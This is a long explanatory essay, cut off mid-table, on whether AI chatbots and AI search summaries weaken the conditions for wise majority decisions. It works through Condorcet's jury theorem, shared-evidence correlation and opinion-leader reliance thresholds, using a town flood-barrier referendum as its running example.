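# Do AI-mediated information sources undermine the conditions for wise collective decisions?

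## Wise collective decisions and the spread of AI answers

Epistemic democracy is the view that democratic procedures are valuable at least partly because they tend to reach correct or better decisions. Its supporters rely on a family of mathematical results, the oldest of which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. According to these results, a large group of fallible people can judge better than any one of its members, provided that the members are right more often than wrong and that their mistakes largely cancel. Both conditions depend on what voters know and where they learned it. People now ask chatbots many of the questions they used to take to search engines, newspapers or each other, so this change could affect the quality of what they decide together.

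### What makes a decision wise

A hypothetical town at the mouth of a river holds a referendum on a flood barrier that would cost $60 million and last 50 years. A severe flood would do $200 million of damage. If the chance of one is 1 in 100 each year, the expected damage over 50 years is $100 million, so the barrier is worth building. If the chance is 1 in 300, the expected damage is about $33 million, so the barrier isn't worth building. The break-even point is a yearly chance of 0.6%, or about 1 in 167. These figures assume that the barrier stops every severe flood and that a dollar of damage in year 50 counts as much as a dollar today. The vote doesn't affect the true chance of a flood, which depends on the river and the sea.

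Here, a wise decision is one that is correct, or better than the alternatives, by a standard that does not depend on the vote. David Estlund's *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* (1997) calls such standards "procedure-independent", meaning that they are logically independent of the procedure that produced the outcome. Correctness can come in degrees, since a barrier slightly too low is still better than none. A town could also weigh the evidence well and still choose wrongly, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes, the available evidence is sometimes inconclusive. A wise voting procedure is therefore one that tends to produce wise decisions, and one bad result doesn't show that a procedure is unwise.

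Estlund argues that if people wanted only a fair procedure from a referendum, the town could toss a coin, because "nothing could be fairer" between two sides. The town could also debate for months and then draw at random from the options that still had any support, which would be as fair as a vote. If that seems a bad way to decide about a flood barrier, the likely reason is that a vote after a debate has some tendency to find the better option, which a random draw lacks.

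On Estlund's view, epistemic proceduralism, a decision is legitimate because it came from a fair procedure that reasonable citizens can accept as better than random at finding right answers, and as the best such procedure, even though it is sometimes wrong. He rejects the stronger view, which he attributes to Rousseau, that a decision binds people only when it is correct, because every outvoted citizen who believed the majority mistaken could then deny the law's authority. Many democratic theorists also reject epistemic proceduralism and hold that equal treatment is enough to make a decision legitimate. But someone who values elections only for their fairness can still want to know whether the town will make the right decision about the barrier.

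A vote can also be a way of giving most people what they want. On that reading a resident who votes "no" because she dislikes taxes has made no claim that could be false, and a majority can't be mistaken. Schwartzberg (2015), in *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges*, traces the modern epistemic view to a dispute over exactly this. The political scientist William Riker had argued in 1982 that adding up individual preferences gives results too unstable and ambiguous to express any popular will. Joshua Cohen answered in 1986 with a different account of what voters are doing. It has three elements:

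- an independent standard of correct decisions;
- votes that express beliefs about which policy meets that standard, as opposed to personal preferences;
- a process in which people adjust their beliefs, partly in light of what others believe.

Shared sources start to cause problems when people adjust their beliefs. A neighbor's opinion about the barrier gives a resident new evidence only to the extent that the neighbor formed it in a different way than the resident did.

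In practice, judging and preferring are hard to separate, and bad information can spoil a vote whichever one voters are doing. A resident who asks only whether the barrier would leave her own household better off still needs to know how likely a flood is, and if she is misinformed she may vote against her own interest.

### Whether politics has correct answers

Some critics think political questions have no correct answers for a majority to find. Schwartzberg lists several sources of this suspicion: people who claim to have the truth may coerce others in its name, standards of correctness may rest on moral or religious doctrines that not everyone shares, and most questions before a modern democracy may not have true answers. Suppose, in the barrier example, that the riverside street is poor, the hill is rich, and everyone pays the tax. Two residents could agree on every number and still disagree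 about whether the people on the hill owe the people by the river protection, and if no fact settles that question, a vote can't find the correct answer to it.

The usual reply begins by separating logical, empirical and normative facts, a distinction made in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Whether the town's calculations are correct is a logical matter, the yearly chance of a flood is an empirical one, and what residents on the hill owe those by the river is a normative one. The critics and their opponents disagree only about the normative part, and even there the epistemic view doesn't require moral realism, the position that moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks. It is also compatible with constructivism, the view that people make moral facts through agreement or shared practice, as long as they make them before the vote. If the town has long accepted that it protects every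 home at common expense, a majority can vote in line with that principle or against it. Estlund notes that the epistemic view also allows theories that define the right answer as whatever people would agree to in an ideal discussion, because that discussion is separate from the actual referendum.

This reply seems right for the barrier but less convincing elsewhere. What color to paint the barrier is probably a matter of taste, with no correct answer on any theory. Vague questions are a more common problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that in a presidential election, it's unclear whether voters are supposed to judge who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences, and the right answer may differ. Schwartzberg herself would drop the independent standard and keep only the idea that votes express judgments. Someone who thinks that moral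 claims are never true or false will accept the reply only for factual political questions.

The part of politics that depends on facts is large, though, at least by voters' own account. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a July and August poll of 1,036 US adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 77% said they rely on facts more than on their values when thinking about climate change, 76% said so about the economy, and 49% about abortion. People may overstate how much they rely on facts, and no poll can show that correct answers exist. But most voters think they are judging facts on most issues. People also agree more easily on failures than on successes. Residents with very different morals would all call a flooded hospital a bad outcome.

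### How AI came between citizens and their sources

A resident who wants to know the odds of a flood can now get an answer without reading anything a person wrote. She might ask an AI assistant, a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. These assistants run on large language models, which are systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Or she might read the AI summary above a search engine's links. Both are AI-mediated information sources because an AI system composes the answer she reads. She may also come across synthetic media, meaning images, audio, video or text generated by AI, including fakes of real people. CyberScoop reported that campaigns in the 2026 US midterms were using such fakes of their opponents.

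NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. He had it list the races, told it his political principles, and worked through the candidates issue by issue. In one reply, ChatGPT wrote that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare candidates by criteria he chose. But McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates. Other voters told NPR that they use chatbots to check viral claims and to research races lower down the ballot, where news coverage is thin. A voter might do the same for a local referendum on a flood barrier, which is technical and barely reported.

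The reported number of people who get answers from AI depends a great deal on the question asked. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* draws on a Change Research poll of 1,892 registered US voters in May. The broadest survey is the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* (2026), with almost 100,000 respondents in 48 markets. Its chapter on chatbots is *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026).

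| What people say they do | Share | Who answered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read AI summaries in search results | 60% | US adults | Pew Research Center |
| Use chatbots at all | about half | US adults | Pew Research Center |
| Use chatbots to search for information | about 40% | US adults | Pew Research Center |
| Plan to seek political information from chatbots | 15% | US registered voters | *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* |
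| Get news from chatbots | 13% | US adults | Pew Research Center |
| Get information about the government from a chatbot daily | 11% | US adults | AP-NORC |
| Use chatbots for news in a given week | 10% | 48 markets | Reuters Institute |
| Go first to a chatbot to check midterm news | 4% | US adults | AP-NORC |
| Have AI as their main source of news | 1% | 48 markets | Reuters Institute |

Pew's figure for searching for information with chatbots is a share of all adults, so most people who use chatbots search for information with them. Some press accounts, including NPR's, instead give it as a share of chatbot users.

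The Reuters Institute found that weekly use of AI for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, with much of the growth in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Press Gazette noted that the same survey shows no rise in the UK or the US. Use is highest among the young (17% in the youngest group, 5% in the oldest) and among people who already follow the news closely.

The small numbers at the bottom of the table probably understate how often AI composes what voters read. In the AP-NORC poll, 37% of Americans go first to an internet search to check news about the midterms, and that search may well return an AI summary. Google restricts these summaries for breaking news but shows them for background questions such as "how likely is a severe flood here?"

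### The argument that AI undermines wise decisions

The worry about all this can be put as an argument with five premises:

1. Majorities track the truth only if voters are competent, meaning that each is more likely than not to judge the question correctly, and their errors largely cancel.
2. Many citizens now draw on a few AI systems.
3. Those systems share errors and pass them on.
4. Persuasion and synthetic media lower voters' competence.
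5. Nothing gained offsets this, compared with the sources people used before.

Therefore, AI-mediated information sources undermine wise collective decisions.

Suppose the true chance of a severe flood in the town is 1 in 100 a year. Some residents who judge for themselves overestimate the risk because they remember a childhood flood too vividly, and others underestimate it because they have never seen one, so their errors tend to cancel. But four residents in ten ask an assistant, which draws on an outdated study and answers 1 in 300, so their errors all push toward "no". Then a fabricated video circulates in which the town engineer says that the barrier won't work. When a genuine recording later shows a council member hiding the flood data, he dismisses it as another fake. Fakes make such denials easier to believe, a benefit known as the liar's dividend.

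The premises are not equally secure. The "only if" about majorities goes beyond what Condorcet proved, since his theorem gives conditions under which majorities succeed but doesn't cover what happens when those conditions fail. Later theorists have shown that majorities can stay reliable despite some dependence between voters, so it matters how much dependence there is, not only whether there is any.

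Surveys give mixed evidence on whether citizens draw on a few AI systems. Chatbot use is concentrated. Pew Research Center found that 44% of US adults use ChatGPT, roughly nine in ten of those who use any chatbot, and about a quarter use Gemini. Reliance on chatbots for politics is much more limited. In the AP-NORC poll, 78% of adults got information about the government from a chatbot less than once a week or never, and 71% had little or no trust in what chatbots told them about it. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that about 56% never use chatbots to learn about politics. However, distrust among non-users does little to protect people who do use chatbots. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of users trust news from chatbots, against 17% of non-users.

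Whether an error in a chatbot's answer affects how people vote depends on what they do after reading it. Across the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through to the original source. So fewer than half of users say they regularly click through. About a third of users also ask a chatbot to judge how reliable a news source is. If the same system supplies both a claim and the check on it, one fault could make both wrong.

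The rest of the argument depends on how AI compares with older sources. Residents already relied on the same television news and local paper instead of measuring the river themselves, and this shared evidence caused voters' errors to be correlated long before chatbots existed. Those sources are still used far more than AI. *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (The Online Citizen, 2026) reports Reuters Institute figures of 54% for social media and video networks, 52% for television and 51% for news organizations' own sites and apps. To undermine collective decisions, AI would have to make them worse than they already were, and it could improve them instead. If an assistant made the residents who consult it much better judges of flood risk, the majority might be right more often even though many of its votes relied on the same source.

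In a Pew Research Center survey, three in ten US adults said chatbots help keep them informed, and only 5% said chatbots hurt. But feeling informed is weak evidence of being informed. Rafael Batista, a Johns Hopkins University researcher who studies how AI affects behavior, told NPR that a chatbot may select material that reinforces a voter's existing views, "so you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world." A resident in that position would be more confident in her vote on the barrier but no more likely to be right.

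## Condorcet's jury theorem: competence and independence

The theorem that Condorcet published in 1785 depends on how often voters are right and whether their mistakes occur together, not on how confident they feel. The theorem, which later writers named after him, covers only the simplest case in his *Essai*. Urken points out in *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai* that Condorcet also discussed voters of unequal ability and voters who influence each other, and that he repeatedly wrote that voters' competence matters more than any other feature of a voting system.

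### The theorem and its proof

An odd number of people, n, vote between two options, exactly one of which is correct. Each person votes for the option she believes to be correct. In the modern version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem has two premises:

- Competence: every voter has the same probability p of voting correctly, and p is greater than one half.
- Independence: one voter's being right or wrong tells you nothing about whether another is right or wrong.

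If both hold, the probability that the majority is right increases with n and approaches 1 as n grows without limit. If p is below one half, the same mathematics works in reverse and the probability falls toward 0. For the referendum on the flood barrier, this gives the following chances that the majority votes correctly:

| Number of voters | p = 0.45 | p = 0.51 | p = 0.55 | p = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
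| 11 | 37% | 53% | 63% | 75% |
| 101 | 16% | 58% | 84% | 98% |
| 1,001 | under 0.1% | 74% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 10,001 | practically 0 | 98% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A majority of 1,001 residents is almost always right if each has a competence of 0.55, which is barely better than a coin toss, and almost always wrong if each has a competence of 0.45. Nobody in the town can observe p directly, so the theorem offers little reassurance unless there is a reason to think that p is above one half.

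The proof that majorities approach certainty uses the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent trials settles near its expected value. Each vote is a trial that scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The share of correct votes then has an expected value of p and a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so it varies less and less around p as the electorate grows. The majority goes wrong only if this share falls below one half, which means straying from p by more than p − ½. By Chebyshev's inequality, a general bound on how often a quantity strays far from its expected value, the chance of this is at most

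p(1 − p) / [n(p − ½)²].

With p = 0.55 the bound is 99/n, which is 1% for 9,900 voters and 0.1% for 99,000. The true chances are much smaller, but a bound that shrinks to zero is enough for the proof. The proof uses independence to show that the variance of the share of correct votes shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If votes tended to move together, the variance wouldn't shrink this way, and the share could stay far from p however many people voted.

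A separate argument shows that every enlargement of the group helps. If two more residents join the vote, they can change the result only if the two sides were one vote apart. They correct a wrong majority if they are both right, and overturn a correct one if they are both wrong. These two outcomes occur in the ratio of p to 1 − p, so with p = 0.55, the new voters correct 11 wrong majorities for every 9 correct ones they overturn.

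The result also holds for questions with more than two options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian List and Robert Goodin proved in 2001 that a large electorate's most popular choice is almost certainly correct if each voter is more likely to pick the correct option than any particular wrong one. If the town had three barrier designs to choose from, a competence of 0.4 would be enough, provided that each voter had only a 0.3 chance of picking each wrong design.

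The theorem assumes that jurors vote sincerely, but a juror who wants only the right verdict might have a reason not to. She might reason that her vote matters only if the others are evenly split, that an even split would be evidence against her own view, and that she should therefore vote against it. This probably doesn't matter much in a large electorate, because the chance of casting the deciding vote is so small that even a slight wish to vote honestly outweighs the strategic reason.

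### Causal and probabilistic independence

A secret ballot keeps voters from copying one another, which secures causal independence, meaning that the votes do not influence one another. But the theorem needs probabilistic independence, meaning that the votes carry no information about one another. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, connect the two through the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that when things tend to occur together without affecting each other, they have a common cause. Two residents who have never met and vote in separate booths may both have read the same engineer's report. If the report is misleading, both are likely to be wrong.

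Common causes other than shared evidence can also link people's errors. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that asks a group of economists, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming, and keeps them apart so that they can't influence each other. Their forecasts will still tend to be wrong together, because they read the same published figures and interpret them with the same theories. Weather that gives them all headaches would also link their errors.

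An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the engineer's report is sound in 75% of decisions like the one about the barrier and misleading in the rest. Each resident judges correctly with probability 0.6 when the report is sound and 0.4 when it is misleading, so her overall competence is 0.55, as in the table above. But if one resident is wrong, the chance that the report was misleading rises from 25% to 33%, and the chance that the next resident is right drops from 55% to 53%. If ten residents in a row are wrong, the chance that the next one is right drops to 41%.

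| Number of voters | Majority correct, independent votes | Majority correct, shared report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 11 | 63% | 63% |
| 101 | 84% | 74% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 75% |

With 11 voters, the shared report hardly matters, because most of the majority's mistakes still come from individuals' chance errors. Beyond a few hundred voters, those errors almost completely cancel, so whether the majority is right depends on whether the report is sound, and adding more voters doesn't change that. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes independence as perhaps the theorem's hardest assumption to relax, and arguably the most consequential in practice.

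### Conditioning on the facts

The residents' votes in this example are correlated only because the report may be either sound or misleading. Among decisions with a sound report, knowing that one resident erred doesn't help predict whether another did, and the same is true among decisions with a misleading report. Jury theorists can therefore recover a form of independence by conditioning on the common causes, which means calculating the probabilities separately for each form those causes might take.

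Many versions of the theorem hold fixed only which option is correct, which removes one source of correlation between votes. If a dangerous river is easier to recognize than a safe one, say because old floods left marks on the buildings, residents will tend to be right together when the river is dangerous and wrong together when it is safe. Even with the correct option fixed, the report could be sound or misleading, which would also correlate votes. To secure independence, an analyst has to fix everything that could affect two or more votes, including the report, the local debate, the newspaper's coverage, and even the heat on polling day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls whatever the analyst holds fixed "the facts".

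The premises of the Conditional Jury Theorem are that, given any particular facts, the votes are independent and every voter has the same competence, which is above one half. As in Condorcet's theorem, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with a probability that approaches one.

The independence premise is plausible if the ballot is secret and we condition on enough of the facts that influence residents' votes. But the competence premise then requires residents to be right more often than wrong even when the report is misleading, and a misleading report makes most of its readers wrong.

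Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, showed how easy it is to miss this problem. If the judges on a court decide most cases correctly, they seem competent. If nothing links their votes given the evidence in a particular case, they also seem independent. Both statements may be true, but they use different notions of probability. Competence here is a success rate over many cases with different evidence, while independence holds within one case whose evidence is fixed.

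In a single case, an observer usually can't know whether the judges are competent. An innocent defendant might falsely confess to protect the real murderer, and then most of the judges will probably convict him. To find out whether the evidence is misleading, the observer would need to know who committed the murder, and then she wouldn't need the judges. Over many cases, competence is plausible but independence fails. Suppose 99 of the first 100 voters chose the wrong option. The most likely explanation is misleading evidence, so the next voter is probably wrong as well.

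The more facts an analyst conditions on, the more plausible it is that votes are independent, and the less plausible it is that voters are competent whatever those facts turn out to be. The two premises are in tension in realistic decisions, but they are logically compatible, since a group whose shared evidence never misled it could satisfy both.

Independence given the facts and competence on average are not enough for the jury theorem to hold, as Dietrich and Spiekermann show. In their example, half of all problems are easy, and each voter gets them right with probability 0.99. The other half are difficult, and that probability falls to 0.49. A single voter is right 74% of the time, but a majority vote among 1,001 people is right only about 63% of the time, and among 10,001 people about 51%. Large groups are almost always right about the easy problems and almost always wrong about the difficult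 ones, because even a slight lean toward error becomes decisive when enough people vote.

### The competence-sensitive theorem

Dietrich and Spiekermann replace the competence premise with a weaker one, a tendency to competence. A voter's competence given the facts varies with the facts, and it may sometimes be below one half. The premise is that it exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by the same amount. So a competence of 0.6 must be at least as common as 0.4, and 0.8 at least as common as 0.2. One of their illustrations has this distribution:

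| Competence given the facts | Share of problems |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 35% |
| 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 10% |
| 0.0 | 5% |

The Competence-Sensitive Jury Theorem combines this premise, and equal competence among voters, with independence given the facts. Larger majorities are still more reliable, or at least no less reliable. But as the electorate grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches

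P(the facts favor the truth) + ½ × P(the facts are neutral).

Facts favor the truth when they make each voter more likely to be right than wrong, and a very large majority is then practically certain to be right. If the facts are misleading, it is practically certain to be wrong. Neutral facts give each voter a competence of exactly one half, so a majority of any size is right half the time. In the distribution above, a single voter is right 57% of the time and a very large majority 65% of the time, because the facts favor the truth in 65% of the problems. If the facts favored the truth in 70% of decisions, were neutral in 10% and misled voters in 20%, the majority's chance of being right would approach 75% as the group grew.

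The premise rules out the example with 0.99 and 0.49, since a competence of 0.49 would have to be matched by one of 0.51 that is at least as common. This symmetry is a strong assumption about real problems. *Independent Opinions?* proves a simpler theorem in which competence is p on easy problems and 1 − p on hard ones, and notes that it fails if the two competences are at different distances from one half. Larger groups may then do worse even when most problems are easy. The formula for the limit holds more generally because it doesn't need the symmetry, only the law of large numbers applied to each set of facts in turn. Referendums and national elections usually have enough voters for the limit to be a good approximation.

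No theorem can settle whether facts point to the truth more often than they mislead. Dietrich argues that being usually wrong is unstable, since a person who noticed it could reverse all her judgments and be usually right. This seems plausible when people learn the outcome quickly, as with tomorrow's weather, but the argument is weaker for much of politics. For example, a resident who misjudges the risk of a flood that has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year may never find out that she was wrong.

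### Why infallibility is the wrong benchmark

Dietrich and Spiekermann calculate that, under Condorcet's theorem, a majority of 100,000 voters with a competence of only 0.51 would be right with a probability of about 0.99999999987. Most modern democracies are larger than that. If the theorem described them, they would almost never be wrong about a factual question with two possible answers, but no real electorate has ever had such a record, and neither have experts. Very few economists foresaw that the banking crisis of 2008 would bring a major recession in 2009, and polling ten times as many economists who trusted the same figures wouldn't have helped.

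Large groups stay fallible because the evidence available to them is limited. A group may be an exception if its members each produce new evidence, like doctors who each run their own test on the same patient. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that something in the patient's physiology may make all the tests unreliable. Similarly, if every resident of the town measured the river herself during the same dry decade, the whole town could underestimate the risk.

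Critics of epistemic democracy have often targeted Condorcet's version of the jury theorem. John Rawls doubted that votes could be independent enough, and even Estlund called the theorem "too shaky a basis" for an epistemic view. These objections are weaker against a theorem whose premises allow shared evidence and whose conclusion allows large majorities to be wrong.

The choice of theorem also affects how harmful AI appears. Any widely used source, whether an AI assistant or a local newspaper, violates the independence premise of Condorcet's theorem. The competence-sensitive theorem allows a comparison with older sources, based on the limit of majority accuracy before and after people began using the assistant. For example, large majorities would be right more often if adding the assistant raised the share of decisions in which the town's sources favored the truth from 75% to 80%, and less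 often if it lowered that share to 70%.

In a very large electorate, the assistant changes the outcome only where it moves residents' competence across one half. If it raises their competence from 0.6 to 0.8, each resident is better informed, but the majority would have been right anyway. A much smaller improvement, from 0.48 to 0.52, would turn a wrong majority into a correct one. Similarly, a small bias on a question where competence is just above one half could do more damage than a large bias elsewhere.

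Theorists had a similar argument about public debate long before chatbots. Debate gives voters shared evidence, which makes their votes less independent in Condorcet's sense, and some writers concluded that it threatens the wisdom of majorities. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that debate doesn't threaten independence if we judge independence given all the facts, including the debate itself. On their view, debate matters through its effect on competence. They expect that effect to be generally good, though debate can also spread misleading evidence.

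An AI assistant can go into the facts in the same way, but the optimism about debate may not apply to it. Debate usually helps because it adds other people's sources to each voter's own. An assistant might also add sources, by drawing on reports that a resident would never have found. But if she reads its answer instead of the sources she used before, she may end up with fewer.

### When some voters know more than others

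All three theorems assume that every voter is equally competent, but real towns include both hydrologists and people who have never thought about the river. Unequal competence mainly weakens the claim that larger groups do better. If a hydrologist who is right 90% of the time is joined by two residents who are each right 55% of the time, the majority of the three is right only about 75% of the time. It takes roughly 150 such residents before the majority is as reliable as the hydrologist alone. If each newcomer is much less competent than the one before, the majority's reliability can even fall toward one half as the group grows. Condorcet recognized this danger, and in a passage reproduced in *Condorcet, la démocratie et les lumières*, he wrote that a very numerous assembly cannot be composed of very enlightened men.

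The result that large groups approach certainty holds up better when voters differ in competence. Berend and Paroush (1998), in *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?*, worked out the exact conditions for it when voters are independent but unequal. A sufficient condition is that average competence settles at a value above one half as the group grows, even if many voters are usually wrong. Inequality can help when the average is the same. *More, better or different?* (2024) compares three jurors who each have a competence of 0.7 with three whose competences are 1, 1 and 0.1. The equal jurors reach a correct majority 78% of the time, while the unequal jurors always do because the two perfect jurors outvote the poor one.

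It is harder to show that average competence is above one half at all. Romaniega (2021), in *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, modeled an electorate about which nobody has any evidence by drawing competences at random from a distribution that favors neither right nor wrong judgments. In that case, the theorem's conclusion almost certainly fails. Anyone who appeals to the theorem therefore needs evidence that voters are competent, or some way to give better judges more weight.

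Unequal competence can also protect a town from a misleading report. Suppose the engineer's report is misleading, and residents who rely on it are right with probability 0.3, while residents who know the river from their own work are right with probability 0.85. If 40% of voters know the river, average competence is 0.52, and in a large electorate the majority will probably vote correctly. If one in four of the voters who know the river relied on the report instead, average competence would drop to about 0.47, and the majority would probably vote wrongly.

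## How a shared source limits what a majority can get right

When residents who know the river start relying on the engineer's report, they replace their own judgment with a shared one. *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989) provides the standard model of this swap. It adds an opinion leader to Condorcet's setup, meaning a single source whose judgment each voter copies with some probability. The leader could be a politician, a newspaper or an AI assistant, because the model describes the leader only by how often it is right and how often voters copy it.

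### The opinion-leader model

The model has three numbers:

- p, the competence of a voter who judges for herself;
- q, the probability that the leader is right;
- π, the reliance rate, which is the probability that a voter copies the leader and doesn't use her own judgment.

The leader doesn't vote. Voters form their own judgments independently of each other and of the leader, and each decides separately whether to copy the leader. Boland and colleagues assumed that the leader is as competent as the voters. According to *Bridging Dependence* (Karge 2026), *Courts of many minds* (Spiekermann and Goodin 2012) dropped that assumption. Modeling an AI assistant requires the more general version, because the assistant may be much more competent than the people who consult it, or less competent.

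The reliance rate π is an average over the whole electorate. If 40% of residents consult an assistant and copy its answer on a quarter of questions, π is 0.1. In the model, everyone who asks gets the same answer, and voters are just as likely to copy a wrong answer as a right one. Either simplification could fail for a real assistant.

### The threshold

If the assistant is right about the flood barrier, a resident votes correctly when she copies it or when she judges for herself and gets it right, so her probability of voting correctly is π + (1 − π)p. If the assistant is wrong, she votes correctly only when she judges for herself and gets it right, so the probability drops to (1 − π)p.

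Once the assistant's answer is fixed, nothing else links the votes, so Condorcet's reasoning applies to each case separately. When the assistant is right, a large majority is practically certain to be right as well, as long as p is above one half. When the assistant is wrong, a large majority can still be right, but only if (1 − π)p is above one half. Rearranging gives the threshold:

π < 1 − 1/(2p).

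Below the threshold, enough voters think for themselves to correct the assistant's errors, and the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the electorate grows. Above it, the majority in a large electorate gives the assistant's answer whether or not it is right, so the majority's accuracy approaches the assistant's own accuracy, q.

| Competence of voters who judge for themselves | Highest reliance rate a large majority can survive |
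|---|---|
| 0.51 | 2% |
| 0.55 | 9% |
| 0.60 | 17% |
| 0.70 | 29% |
| 0.80 | 38% |
| 0.90 | 44% |

For p = 0.6 the exact threshold is one sixth. The threshold doesn't depend on the assistant's own accuracy, which affects only how often the assistant is wrong. When it is wrong, whether the majority is still right depends only on what share of voters copy it and how accurate the others are.

These thresholds are low for electorates whose voters are only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. If the 4% of adults in the AP-NORC poll who go first to a chatbot for midterm news copied every answer, and nobody else used AI, an electorate with a competence of 0.55 would still choose correctly when the chatbot was wrong, but one with a competence of 0.51 wouldn't. The real reliance rate could be lower, because people don't copy everything they read, or higher, because many more people see AI summaries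 when they search.

With more than two options, the threshold depends on how much more likely voters are to choose the correct option than its closest rival. Karge shows that if this margin is at least d, a large electorate succeeds whenever π is below d/(1 + d). In the earlier example with three barrier designs, the margin is 0.1, so the threshold is about 9%. With two options, the formula reduces to the one above.

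The threshold is a special case of a result that Aksu (2026) proves in *Odds Law*. Shared causes of error keep the majority's error rate above a fixed level, however many people vote, if and only if those causes can make voters less accurate than chance.

### Better-informed voters and a worse majority

Suppose 101 residents vote, each with a competence of 0.6. An assistant that is right 90% of the time becomes available, and residents copy it 30% of the time, which is above the threshold of one sixth.

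| | Without the assistant | Assistant right (90% of questions) | Assistant wrong (10% of questions) | Overall with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual voter correct | 60% | 72% | 42% | 69% |
| Majority of 101 correct | 98% | over 99.99% | 5% | 90.5% |

Every resident is now better informed, but the town makes the wrong decision almost five times as often. The residents' errors nearly always cancelled without the assistant, but now they cancel reliably only when it is right. When it is wrong, only 42% of residents can be expected to vote correctly, so a majority gets the right answer only by chance. In a much larger electorate, that chance becomes negligible, and the majority is right only when the assistant is, which is 90% of the time.

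The same assistant would help a small committee. A majority of 11 people, each with a competence of 0.6, is right 75% of the time without the assistant and 88% of the time with it. A group this small can't cancel many of its members' errors, so it gains more from making each member better informed. With these numbers, the assistant stops helping at about 45 voters. Evidence that AI improves small groups' decisions therefore doesn't show that it improves elections.

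Making an assistant more accurate can make the majority less accurate, because people are more likely to copy a source they know to be good. *Are good leaders truly good?* (Cato and Inoue, 2022) gives an example in which voters who judge for themselves are right 55% of the time. A good leader is right 80% of the time and voters copy it at a rate of 0.20, while a bad leader is right 60% of the time and voters copy it at a rate of 0.05. If the copying rate is above about 0.09, a large majority will be wrong whenever the leader is wrong. The majority is therefore right only 80% of the time with the good leader, but is almost certain to be right with the bad leader, whose copying rate is below that threshold.

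Cato and Inoue find an even stronger result for perfectly rational voters who know how accurate the leader is. When a voter disagrees with the leader, she follows whichever judgment is more reliable. If each resident is right 60% of the time and the assistant is right 61% of the time, all of them should copy the assistant, and the accuracy of a majority vote in a large group falls from near certainty to 61%. Copying makes each resident's vote slightly more likely to be correct, but the vote no longer uses any of the residents' own information.

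In other cases, a more accurate source is better. Cato and Inoue find that groups of up to about 140 voters do better with the more accurate of two rarely copied leaders. If voters copy two leaders often enough that both are above the threshold, a very large electorate also does better with the more accurate one. Once most people rely on an assistant, any increase in its accuracy raises the majority's accuracy by the same amount.

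### Knowing when to disagree

People can consult a source and still judge for themselves when to follow it. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, gives the example of a reader who agrees with *New York Times* editorials seven times out of ten and hopes that her three disagreements are well chosen. Estlund calls it blind partial deference if she chooses them no better than at random, and in all but a few special cases this makes her errors depend on those of other readers. But she may know the newspaper's blind spots, or the commercial pressures on it, and disagree mostly when it is wrong.

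Estlund argues that voters who choose well enough when to defer can stay independent of each other. In his main example, a leader is right 80% of the time, and two voters each agree with the leader 60% of the time and are each right 60% of the time. He assigns probabilities to the possible combinations so that both voters are right 36% of the time, as independence requires (0.6 × 0.6). Deference has made both voters more accurate without making their errors correlated, so the jury theorem still seems to apply.

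The example works for two voters but not for a large electorate. Each voter in it is right 62.5% of the time when the leader is right and 50% of the time when the leader is wrong. If everyone in a town were like this, the expected share of correct votes would move between 62.5% and 50% depending on the leader, which alone would give the share a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.125², or 0.0025. If the votes were independent and each voter were right 60% of the time, the variance would be only 0.24/n, which is smaller than 0.0025 when there are more than 96 voters. So in any group of more than 96, the leader's successes and failures must make people's votes correlated. Estlund left open whether his cases are plausible in real elections.

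His point about choosing when to defer still matters, because copying can turn a majority against the truth only when the copied answer is wrong. In the example with 101 voters, suppose that residents copy the assistant 32% of the time when it is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. They still copy it about 30% of the time overall, but when it errs, their competence is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 instead of 0.42, so the majority in a large electorate will almost certainly be right. A modest ability to spot the assistant's errors, or a habit of checking answers that seem odd, could protect a large electorate better than raising the assistant's accuracy from 90% to 95%.

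### When other sources already mislead voters

The comparison so far has assumed that members of an electorate without AI make independent errors, but no such electorate exists. Suppose instead that residents already share other sources, such as the local paper and the engineer's report, and that these are misleading on 20% of questions. Residents have a competence of 0.4 on those questions and 0.65 on the rest, so they are still right 60% of the time on average. In line with the competence-sensitive theorem, the majority in a large electorate is right 80% of the time, since it goes wrong whenever the shared sources mislead.

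Now add the same assistant, which is right 90% of the time and which residents copy 30% of the time. Suppose that its errors are independent of the errors in the older sources. There are four possible situations:

| Older sources | Assistant | Share of questions | Residents' competence | Large majority |
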